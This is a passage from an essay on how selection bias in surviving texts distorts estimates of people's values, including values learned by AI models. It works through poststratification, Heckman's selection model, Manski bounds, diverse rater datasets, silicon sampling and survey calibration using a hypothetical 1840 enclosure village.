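Election forecasters often use multilevel regression and poststratification, which steadies the estimate for a small group by pulling it towards the overall average. The formula that Arletti and colleagues give puts a weight of 1/(1 + δ) on the group's own answers, where

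$$\delta_c = \frac{\text{variance within the group}}{\text{number of texts from the group} \times \text{variance between groups}}$$

With the village's true variances (0.16 within the group and 0.04 between groups), ten petitions would get 71 per cent of the weight and two petitions would get 33 per cent. With only two petitions, two-thirds of the estimate for people who could not write would come from an average that includes the literate.

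If no petition survives, the historian has nothing to weight. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains why no statistical technique solves this. If the people in an unobserved group thought differently, the data would be the same, so the data give no reason to prefer one answer over another. A historian could assume that support for enclosure falls steadily with wealth and extend that trend to people poorer than anyone who wrote, but no surviving text could show that the extension was wrong. Anyone who estimates the values of people who lived before writing has the same problem.

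### Writing as a choice

Weighting by group ignores people's reasons for writing. A preference learner could instead model writing as something people do more readily when they hold some values than others:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{value, group}) = P(\text{writes} \mid \text{value, group}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{writes, value, group})$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that a person writes at all, and the second is the chance that they produce this particular text if they do write. Selection is ignorable when the first factor is the same for everyone in a group, whatever they value.

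Suppose 10 per cent of discontented tenants write about their landlord, but only 1 per cent of contented tenants do, and each writes one honest letter. An archive holds 50 complaints and 50 letters of praise. A learner that only counted letters would estimate that half the tenants were discontented. A learner given the writing rates could divide each count by its rate, which gives 500 discontented tenants and 5,000 contented ones. It would then estimate that about 9 per cent of tenants were discontented.

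The other factor accounts for flattery. If a fifth of the discontented tenants who write send praise out of fear, 12 or 13 of the 50 letters of praise are false, and the estimate of discontent rises to 14 per cent. If half of them do, all 50 are false, and the estimate rises to 100 per cent.

Researchers who build preference learners already have mathematics that fits this model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options *C*, including options that nobody listed. If *r* is the reward the person has in mind, ψ(*c*) is what the robot does under option *c*, and β measures how reliably people choose what they want, then

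$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was probably worse than stopping.

A tenant can complain, praise or write nothing. The basic formula leaves out the effort of acting, but Jeon and colleagues point out that it is easy to add. For a tenant who either writes or doesn't, the chance of writing is then

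$$P(\text{writes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{benefit} - \text{cost})}}$$

The discontented write at a rate of 10 per cent, which corresponds to a net benefit of −2.2, and the contented at 1 per cent, which corresponds to −4.6, so the net benefit of writing is 2.4 units higher for the discontented. If the landlord starts evicting critics and fear lowers the net benefit of complaining by 2.4 units, the discontented will also write at 1 per cent. Fifty letters from each side would then imply that half the tenants are discontented.

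Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of spoken instructions is equivalent to the rational speech act model, a mathematical version of Grice's idea that people choose what is worth saying. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) sets out its three steps. A literal listener takes each remark at face value. A speaker weighs how much a remark would tell that listener against the cost of making it:

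$$P(\text{remark} \mid \text{facts}) \propto e^{\log P_{\text{literal}}(\text{facts} \mid \text{remark}) - \text{cost}}$$

A more sophisticated listener then works out which facts would have led the speaker to choose those words.

The model produces reporting bias if silence is treated as a remark that takes no effort. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the village well is clean, and writing a letter takes 2 units of effort. A villager who knows the well is clean will write to say so 12 per cent of the time, and one who knows it is foul will write 73 per cent of the time. A reader who understands this and receives no letter should raise the probability that the well is clean from 95 to 98 per cent.

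That inference is wrong if the villager stayed silent because she could not write. Jeon and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations of a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. When the person chose deliberately, the robot learned more by considering why the person had not used the other option. But a robot that assumed a deliberate choice made much worse inferences when the person chose at random. They advise dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly. Someone who never learned to write did not choose silence, so a learner has to know whether a person could write before it interprets her silence.

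### Why text alone cannot supply the writing rates

The same 100 letters from the same 5,500 tenants are compatible with almost any level of discontent.

| Discontented tenants who write | Contented tenants who write | Number discontented | Share discontented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 500 | 9% |
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 2,750 | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 5,000 | 91% |

A learner that knew the number of tenants could not tell which of these rows is correct, because each would produce the same letters. It would need the ratio of the two writing rates, which it cannot get from the letters because they all come from people who wrote.

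Survey researchers can sometimes learn something about people who never respond from those who respond only after repeated requests. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) used records of how much effort it took to get each person's answer in a follow-up to a 2020 American election survey. Its turnout estimates came close to the official figures, even though nonvoters were less likely to respond. Archives hold no such records for most letters, because nobody asked the other tenants to write. New surveys can measure the rates for living people, but not for tenants in 1840.

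### Heckman's selection model

Economists had a similar problem with wages. They could see what working women earned but not what other women would have earned if they had taken jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed modelling which women worked along with what they earned.

Applied to letters, the model gives each person an opinion and a propensity to write, and people write if their propensity is above some threshold. The two are correlated, and together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. If a share *p* of people write, the average opinion among writers is

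$$E(\text{opinion} \mid \text{writes}) = \mu + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(p)$$

Here μ is the true average, σ the spread of opinion, and ρ the correlation between opinion and the propensity to write. The term λ(*p*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold divided by *p*. It rises from 0.80 when half of the people write to 1.75 when a tenth do, because a smaller group of writers is more extreme.

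Suppose two districts have the same opinions about enclosure, but half the people write letters in the first, which has a free public letter-writer, and only a tenth do in the second. A historian scores letters against enclosure as negative and letters in favour as positive, and the averages are 0.40 in the first district and 0.88 in the second. Under the model, the difference of 0.48 comes from stronger selection in the second district. Dividing it by the difference in λ, about 0.96, gives a ρσ of 0.50. The first district's λ is 0.80, so the true average in both districts is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.80, or zero, even though the letters from both leaned towards enclosure.

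This works because the letter-writer affected who wrote but not what people thought, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. Without such a restriction, the estimate depends entirely on opinion and the propensity to write following the assumed distribution. Manski cites studies from 1979 to 1983 which found that the results are sensitive to this assumption. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) relaxes some of Heckman's assumptions but makes others.

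Credible exclusion restrictions are hard to find, as *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) points out. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) tried using ease of internet access as one, with data from 1,946 people who had answered an American election survey online. Adding it changed the estimated correlation between responding and the answers by no more than 0.05, which is reassuring for that survey.

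Schooling would not satisfy the exclusion restriction for the written record, because it changes what people think as well as whether they can write. Distance from a post office is more promising, though people in remote places may have different values for other reasons. Pollsters can satisfy the restriction by making it easier for a random selection of people to respond, but this is impossible for people who have already died.

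### Manski's bounds

A historian who does not trust any of these assumptions can still work out what the record rules out. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that if an answer has a highest and lowest possible value, so does the average. For a yes-or-no question, the lowest possible support assumes that every silent person would say no, and the highest that every one would say yes:

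$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrote})\,P(\text{wrote}) \;\le\; P(\text{yes}) \;\le\; P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrote})\,P(\text{wrote}) + P(\text{silent})$$

The village record has 72 supporters, and 890 villagers are silent. Support is therefore between 7 per cent, if none of the silent villagers were supporters, and 96 per cent, if all of them were. The range is 89 points wide because 89 per cent of the village is silent. Finding texts by some of those villagers would narrow it, but knowing who was literate would not.

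A weak assumption narrows the range considerably. Suppose that in each group, support among the silent is within 10 percentage points of support among those who wrote. Then between 60 and 80 of the 100 silent literate villagers favour enclosure, as do between 79 and 237 of the other 790 silent villagers.

| Method | Original village | Village where only opponents petition |
|---|---|---|
| Counting texts | 65% | 64% |
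| Weighting by literacy | 30% | 14% |
| Silent within 10 points of writers | 21–39% | 13–23% |
| No assumption about the silent | 7–96% | 7–96% |
| True support | 30% | 30% |

In the second village, support is 20 points higher among silent people who cannot write than among the petitioners, so the 10-point assumption is false and the range does not include the true level of support.

Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, because a conclusion becomes less believable the more a researcher assumes. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) illustrates it with an American election poll that had a response rate of 1.4 per cent. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4 per cent chose Donald Trump. With no assumption about nonrespondents, the margin of error is 49 points. Assuming that between 30 and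 70 per cent of them supported Trump reduces it to 20 points. Many pollsters would find it reasonable to assume that nonrespondents' support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower than respondents'. The best estimate of his support is then 49.5 per cent, with a margin of 5 points, and his apparent lead disappears.

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. Weighting suggests that most people in the original village oppose enclosure. For that to be false, support among villagers who did not write would have to be at least 22 points higher than among the writers in their own group. A historian who knows the village may be able to rule out a difference that large without knowing its exact size.

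*Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) similarly uses a single number to measure how far selection is from being ignorable. Values above 0.5 often imply unrealistic patterns of response, so researchers can sometimes leave out the most extreme cases.

A wide range can still guide a machine's behaviour. If support for enclosure could be anywhere between 7 and 96 per cent, a machine of the kind Russell proposes should ask the villagers before it puts up a fence.

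### Reweighting a language model's training text

A developer could apply the village's weights during pretraining by making each literate villager's text count twice and each petition 80 times. Since a well-trained base model reproduces the proportions in its training text, it should favour enclosure about 30 per cent of the time. But there are only ten petitions, so the model may memorise their wording without learning how other people in the group would argue. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating training text about four times works nearly as well as using new text, and that further repetition helps less and less.

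Developers already weight text, but not to correct for who wrote it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times over on average, but on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl pages. *ToReMi* (2025) changes the weight of each topic during training. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that weighted pretraining text by the writers' social group and checked whether the model's values moved closer to the population's.

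One reason is that developers rarely know who wrote a page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does apply poststratification to a web crawl, to estimate how many pages are machine-written. But it groups pages, partly by how central they are to the web, so the result describes the crawl and not a human population.

Developers could use software to infer each author's group from the text, but small errors can ruin a correction. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all ten petitions in the village but also labels ten of the 100 literate villagers' texts as petitions, seven of which favour enclosure. Although 91 per cent of its labels are correct, the petition group now appears to have 9 supporters in 20, and the weighted estimate rises from 30 to 50 per cent.

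AI writing tools make it harder to guess an author's traits from a text. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), language models rewrote people's texts, and software then guessed the writers' traits. The software labelled writers, including Republicans, as Democrats more often after the rewriting, a very large shift of 1.35 standard deviations. It also labelled more of them as men.

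A random sample of authors whose groups are known can correct such errors. Johansen and colleagues had software guess the sex of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 from their names. It mistook a third of the women for men, which made the gap between men's and women's incomes look smaller than it was (0.71 instead of 0.82 on a logarithmic scale). The researchers then estimated the software's bias using the recorded sex of 326 people chosen at random, and corrected the figure to 0.81. Developers could try the same with web pages, but they would have to identify a random sample of authors, many of whom are anonymous.

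### Asking a model for each group's view

It may be easier to correct the model's answers than the training text. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) asks a model to answer a survey question as members of different groups, defined by traits such as age, education and religion, then averages the answers, weighting each group by its share of the population. This is poststratification with simulated respondents. The paper also offers versions that weight all groups equally or favour small ones.

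The method would suit a model that can reproduce other views but defaults to one. If such a model estimated that 70 per cent of literate villagers and 20 per cent of those who could not write favoured enclosure, the weighted average would be 30 per cent. But if the model's only evidence about those who could not write came from petitions by opponents, it might estimate their support at zero, and the average would be 14 per cent again.

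Models are also better at imitating some groups than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that the simulated people's self-descriptions were systematically more varied for some groups than for others. OpinionGPT, which *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares with ordinary prompting, has 11 add-on modules, each trained only on text by one group, such as Germans or conservatives. That text comes from Reddit, so the German module learned from Germans who answer questions there, and they may not think like other Germans.

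Another method changes how often a model gives each answer. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) collected 1,000 completions of a sentence about a vibrant North American city and gave less weight to the most common ones. The effective number of different answers rose from 13 to 17, and from 53 to 81 for a similar sentence about a celebrity. The method only redistributes weight among answers the model has already given, so it cannot recover a view missing from those answers.

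Varnum suggested to Feltman that researchers could use what psychologists know about social class today to adjust the answers of models trained on old text. This assumes that class affected people's values in ancient Rome much as it does now, and the surviving texts offer few ways to check.

More capable AI will not necessarily solve the problem. Dominitz and Manski report that published machine-learning research mostly handles missing data by deleting incomplete cases, by weighting, or by filling in the gaps, generally on the assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They see no sign that current AI will do better than people at this. They are right that intelligence alone is not enough, because no reader can distinguish two villages that left identical texts. But a machine can read far more than a historian. If it found the landlord's evictions in the county court records,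 it would have some reason to think that opponents of enclosure were keeping quiet.

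## Adding evidence that text lacks

An AI could learn from court records of evictions that opponents of enclosure had reason to keep quiet, but not how many opponents there were. To find that out, somebody has to ask people, watch them, record them or study what they left behind, and each of these methods also misses some people.

### Surveys and behaviour

A probability survey draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so it reaches many who would never write. If an interviewer reads the questions aloud, people who cannot read can answer too. A survey can also ask about things too obvious to write down. The village's 110 texts never mention the well, but if an interviewer asked 100 villagers whether anyone may pollute it, all 100 would say no.

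Surveys still miss people who refuse to answer, and often those who are in prison or homeless. Researchers also choose the questions, and a survey in 1840 probably wouldn't have asked laundresses what they thought of their employers' charity. People can also give answers meant to please the interviewer, as easily as they can flatter a landlord.

Evidence of what people do sometimes corrects what they say. In the 1970s the archaeologist William Rathje had students sort household rubbish in Tucson, Arizona, and they found more beer containers than people's answers to interviewers suggested. But behaviour shows only what someone chose from the options they had. A laundress who stays with an employer who humiliates her may have nowhere else to go, and an AI system without that information would infer that she was content. Shopping and phone records also leave out people with little money or no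 phone.

### Recorded speech and material remains

Oral historians record accounts from people who would not have written their own. Between 1936 and 1938, interviewers for the Federal Writers' Project, an American job-creation scheme, spoke to more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved. Slavery had ended seven decades earlier, so most of them had experienced it as children. Most of the interviewers were white. One Charleston woman apparently appears twice, as Susan Hamlin and Susan Hamilton. She told a white interviewer that her owner had been good to his slaves, and told a Black interviewer about whippings and families sold apart. The second account is more credible because she had less reason to be polite, but most of the others gave only one interview, so their accounts can't be compared in this way.

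Speech recordings collected for AI can still exclude people who cannot read. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes a collection of recordings in Pashto, which has 60 million speakers. The collection grew from 9 contributors to 971 between March and June 2024, but contributors have to read sentences aloud. Someone else usually wrote those sentences, so the recordings show how the contributors speak but not what they want. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected preferences about spoken answers, a method that could suit raters who cannot read, but its participants were Americans, mostly white native English speakers.

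People who lived before writing left only material remains. At Windover in Florida, archaeologists found the skeleton of a boy of about 15 who had spina bifida and died more than 7,000 years ago. He probably could not walk, so others must have fed and carried him, and some researchers took this as evidence of compassion. The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler objected in 1991 that researchers cannot tell from bones whether people helped him gladly or how they treated him otherwise. I think the skeleton is good evidence that his group made an effort to keep him alive, but weak evidence of why. We know about him only because his people buried their dead in a pond where peat preserved the bones.

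### Widening the pool of raters

The people who rate language models' answers already provide some evidence beyond the written record. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, 2023) reviewed research on learning from human feedback and found that nearly all of it relied on crowd workers from a few online platforms. In at least 13 papers, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing examples or judging results.

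Researchers later built three datasets to widen the sample. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk to 21 models, mostly about their own values or controversial subjects, and rate the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons between answers, two-thirds of them not in English. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn each person's answers to existing surveys of values into about 250 examples of preferred and rejected replies.

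| Dataset | People | Countries | Recruitment | Who was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | Prolific, an online platform for paid studies | People without English; few from outside the West or with little schooling |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | A data-labelling company | People without English; few over 55 or with little schooling |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | Face-to-face national surveys | People who declined an interview; most countries |

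PRISM simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody, but did not train one. In the simulation, people outside the group that chose tended to be worse off. When 100 white Americans chose, Americans on average were apparently better off than when a representative 100 did, but non-white Americans were worse off. Even the most popular model would be a person's first choice out of four only 45 per cent of the time. What participants said beforehand they wanted from a model was also only weakly related to how they later explained their ratings.

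Zhang and colleagues found that recruiting more varied raters is not enough if the answers they choose from are all alike. A religious person who tells a chatbot about a loss may want a reply that mentions faith, but choosing among four secular replies can't reveal this. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, preferences varied widely within each country, but the range of English answers from 21 models covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed.

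To remedy this, they asked one model for four replies that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15 to 60 per cent. They then trained a small Llama model to prefer traditional values. When they used PRISM's original replies for training, the model's answers were judged more traditional than those of the untrained model 56 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no change. When they used the more varied replies, this rose to 81 per cent. But GPT-4o chose the preferred replies in this experiment, so it shows that variety makes a value easier to learn but doesn't show that any rater's values reached the model.

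The Community Alignment researchers tried to match the people who use generative AI in each country, a narrower target than the whole population, but fell short. Among the Indian raters, 69 per cent were men, 74 per cent were under 35 and 82 per cent had finished post-secondary education. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers could select a subset balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, but not by education, partly because all the instructions were in English.

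PLURAL avoids some of this because interviewers had visited people. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries and compared each model's answers with a study of that country's culture. The error fell by 16 per cent for Japan, 28 per cent for India, and amounts in between for the other three. Training on Community Alignment instead helped moderately for India and not for Brazil. But the five PLURAL models kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries, so the Indian and Japanese models were much more alike than India and Japan are.

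People missing from the written record were also missing from the tests. The cultural study surveyed middle managers. Agarwal and colleagues then asked people on Prolific which answers were more typical of their country. Participants chose the trained model's answers over the original model's about two-thirds of the time. That test covered only India, Brazil and Japan, because Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

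OpenAI has tried asking people for their reasons. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank answers and write down what a good answer should do. The short version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria for each question, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They used the criteria to score models, not to train them. OpenAI changed some of its written rules for models after consulting the public in this way, and deferred or rejected other changes.

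### Reading records against the grain

Researchers cannot recruit a laundress from 1840 for a study, so historians look for evidence about her in documents that other people wrote for their own purposes. In what they call reading against the grain, historians ask what the writer wanted, what the writer took for granted, and which details the writer had no reason to invent.

In September 1769 Thomas Jefferson advertised in the *Virginia Gazette* for the return of Sandy, an enslaved man of about 35. The advertisement describes a left-handed shoemaker who drank, swore and was "insolent and disorderly" when drunk. He had taken a white horse and his shoemaking tools. Jefferson offered 40 shillings if someone caught him in the county and £10 if he had reached another colony.

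Jefferson wanted strangers to recognise Sandy, so he had good reason to be accurate about the trade, the horse and the tools. Sandy probably took his tools because he meant to earn his own living, as Jefferson expected. "Insolent" is less reliable because it is an owner's word, but it suggests that Sandy sometimes told white people what he thought of them. The rising reward shows that Jefferson thought Sandy might go a long way. These details are good evidence of what Sandy wanted partly because Jefferson didn't write them for that purpose.

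The advertisement does not show whether Sandy was leaving a family or trying to reach one, or what else he hoped for. Such notices also cover only people who escaped and whose owners thought it worth paying to get them back. Most were men, partly because it was harder to run with small children.

In *Venus in Two Acts* (2008), Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery, considered how far a writer may fill such gaps. In 1792 a slave-ship captain, John Kimber, stood trial for murdering two captive girls and was acquitted. The trial record contains almost nothing about one of them except that the crew called her Venus. Hartman wanted to write that the girls had been friends and had comforted each other, but decided against it because the scene would have consoled her and her readers without any support in the record. She allows a writer to imagine what might have happened, as long as the reader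 can see that it is conjecture and the writer does not use it to close the gap.

### Simulated respondents

A language model asked to speak as Sandy will usually supply the family, the hopes and the feelings as confidently as it describes the horse and the tools. We can't measure its errors about Sandy, but researchers have measured such errors for living people. In a method called silicon sampling, they describe a person to a model and ask how that person would answer a survey. The method appeals partly because real surveys are getting more expensive and fewer people respond to them.

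Wang (2026) tested this in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 people from each of 30 countries. The models received up to 20 facts about each person, such as age, education, income and politics. Within a country, the models' answers had almost no relation to people's real answers, with a median correlation of at most 0.03. A simple statistical formula using five traits reached 0.21. The simulated answers were also about 0.6 times as spread out as the real ones.

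The models did somewhat better at ranking countries. When they were given only a person's age and sex, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding more personal details brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the neighbouring countries, without any model, ranked countries about as well and had less than a third of the error. Wang used two small open models, so larger ones may do better, but a model that relies on a country's reputation provides little evidence about people who don't fit that reputation.

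Simulations can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a finding by Bisbee and colleagues that GPT-3.5 made the hostility between American parties and races look about seven times as large as it was. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a simulation can get the distribution of answers to each question roughly right and still misrepresent which attitudes go together. For example, a simulated village might have the right number of people who favour enclosure and the right number who go to church, but the wrong number who do both.

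Simulations are often least accurate for people the record already neglects. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a Singapore study in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

A historian's reading of the advertisement is also partly guesswork, but anyone can check the advertisement and dispute the reading. A developer could similarly require a model to cite a document for each claim about an absent group and to flag any claim that lacks one. This would make the answers shorter and less vivid, as Hartman's restraint does to her writing.

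### Communities that refuse

Some people choose to stay out of the written record. In Aboriginal Australia, for example, custom may restrict a song or ceremony to initiated people. Other communities have seen researchers misuse what they gave. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled with the members in 2010.

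Recordings can be dangerous too. Former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland spoke to a Boston College oral history project on the understanding that it would keep their interviews sealed until they died. From 2011 the police used American courts to obtain some of the tapes.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles for Indigenous data in 2019. The letters stand for:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
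- Authority to control: they should decide how others use it.
- Responsibility: people who use the data must show how they are supporting the communities it came from.
- Ethics: the communities' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

The principles are a response to an earlier set for scientists on making data easy to find and reuse, which did not address who would benefit. *Memory Without Origin* applies the newer principles to archives and argues that letting a company train AI on a collection needs a stronger justification than letting a reader consult it.

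A community that has authority to control its data can still choose to record its speech. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community to record about 300 hours of speech, built its own speech recognition and declined to hand the recordings to outside companies. A developer who wants Māori text or speech may therefore have to negotiate for it and accept a refusal.

Refusal limits how far anyone can correct the record. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 villagers refuse to answer any survey and the other 950 respond. Support for enclosure in the whole village is then uncertain by only 5 percentage points, but among the 50 it could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Giving extra weight to their neighbours' answers would be least reliable on questions such as privacy or trust in outsiders. The wish to be left out is also a preference, perhaps the only one of theirs that a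 learner has evidence of, and simulating their views would override that wish. I think a developer should normally report the gap without trying to fill it, and ask the community before building anything that affects it.

### Calibrating a model with a small survey

Among people who are willing to answer, a small representative survey can correct a model trained on a large biased corpus. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use a method called prediction-powered inference. In the village it would work like this:

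1. Train a model on the 110 texts and ask how likely each kind of villager is to favour enclosure. Suppose it answers 85 per cent for literate people and 45 per cent for the rest. Both figures are too high, since the truth is 70 and 20.
2. Apply these predictions to everyone in the census. With 200 literate villagers and 800 others, the average is 53 per cent.
3. Draw 100 villagers by lot and ask them. Suppose chance brings 28 literate people, of whom 20 are in favour, and 72 others, of whom 14 are. Support in the survey is 34 per cent.
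4. Average the model's predictions for the same 100 people. This gives 56.2 per cent, so the model is 22.2 points too high.
5. Subtract that error from the census average. The result is 30.8 per cent, close to the true 30.

With *f* for the model's prediction, *X* for a person's known traits, *Y* for their real answer, *N* people in the census and *n* in the survey, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

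The survey estimate alone was 4 points too high because the sample happened to include too many literate people. The model is biased, but it correctly predicts more support for enclosure among literate people, which is enough to correct for the unlucky sample. Because literacy was the only known trait, poststratifying the survey would have worked just as well. A model is more useful when the census records so many traits that dividing 100 respondents by all of them would leave too few people in each group.

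The large file in step 2 must represent the whole population. The historian can train the model on the corpus but can't use it in place of the census, because the corpus doesn't show how many people of each kind there are. If the historian averaged the predictions over the 110 people who left texts, the first figure would be 81 per cent and the corrected estimate 59 per cent.

The gain in precision depends on *R*², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model predicts:

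$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

If a model predicts 10 per cent of the variation in answers, 100 interviews give estimates as precise as about 111 would without it. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, with census data as the large file. For estimating averages, models trained on survey answers improved precision as much as about 7 to 12 per cent more interviews would have. Language models helped less, and the gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health.

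Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found that simulated answers alone were biased by 24 to 86 per cent, and that correcting them with real answers cut the bias below 5 per cent. Combining the two gave as much information as conducting up to 14 per cent more interviews. They also found that a researcher with a fixed number of real answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for training the model.

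These gains are modest, which shows that most of the information in the corrected estimate comes from the survey. Any bias in the survey passes into that estimate, so if supporters of enclosure are more willing to talk to interviewers, step 5 will not remove the error. Nobody can carry out step 3 for the village of 1840.
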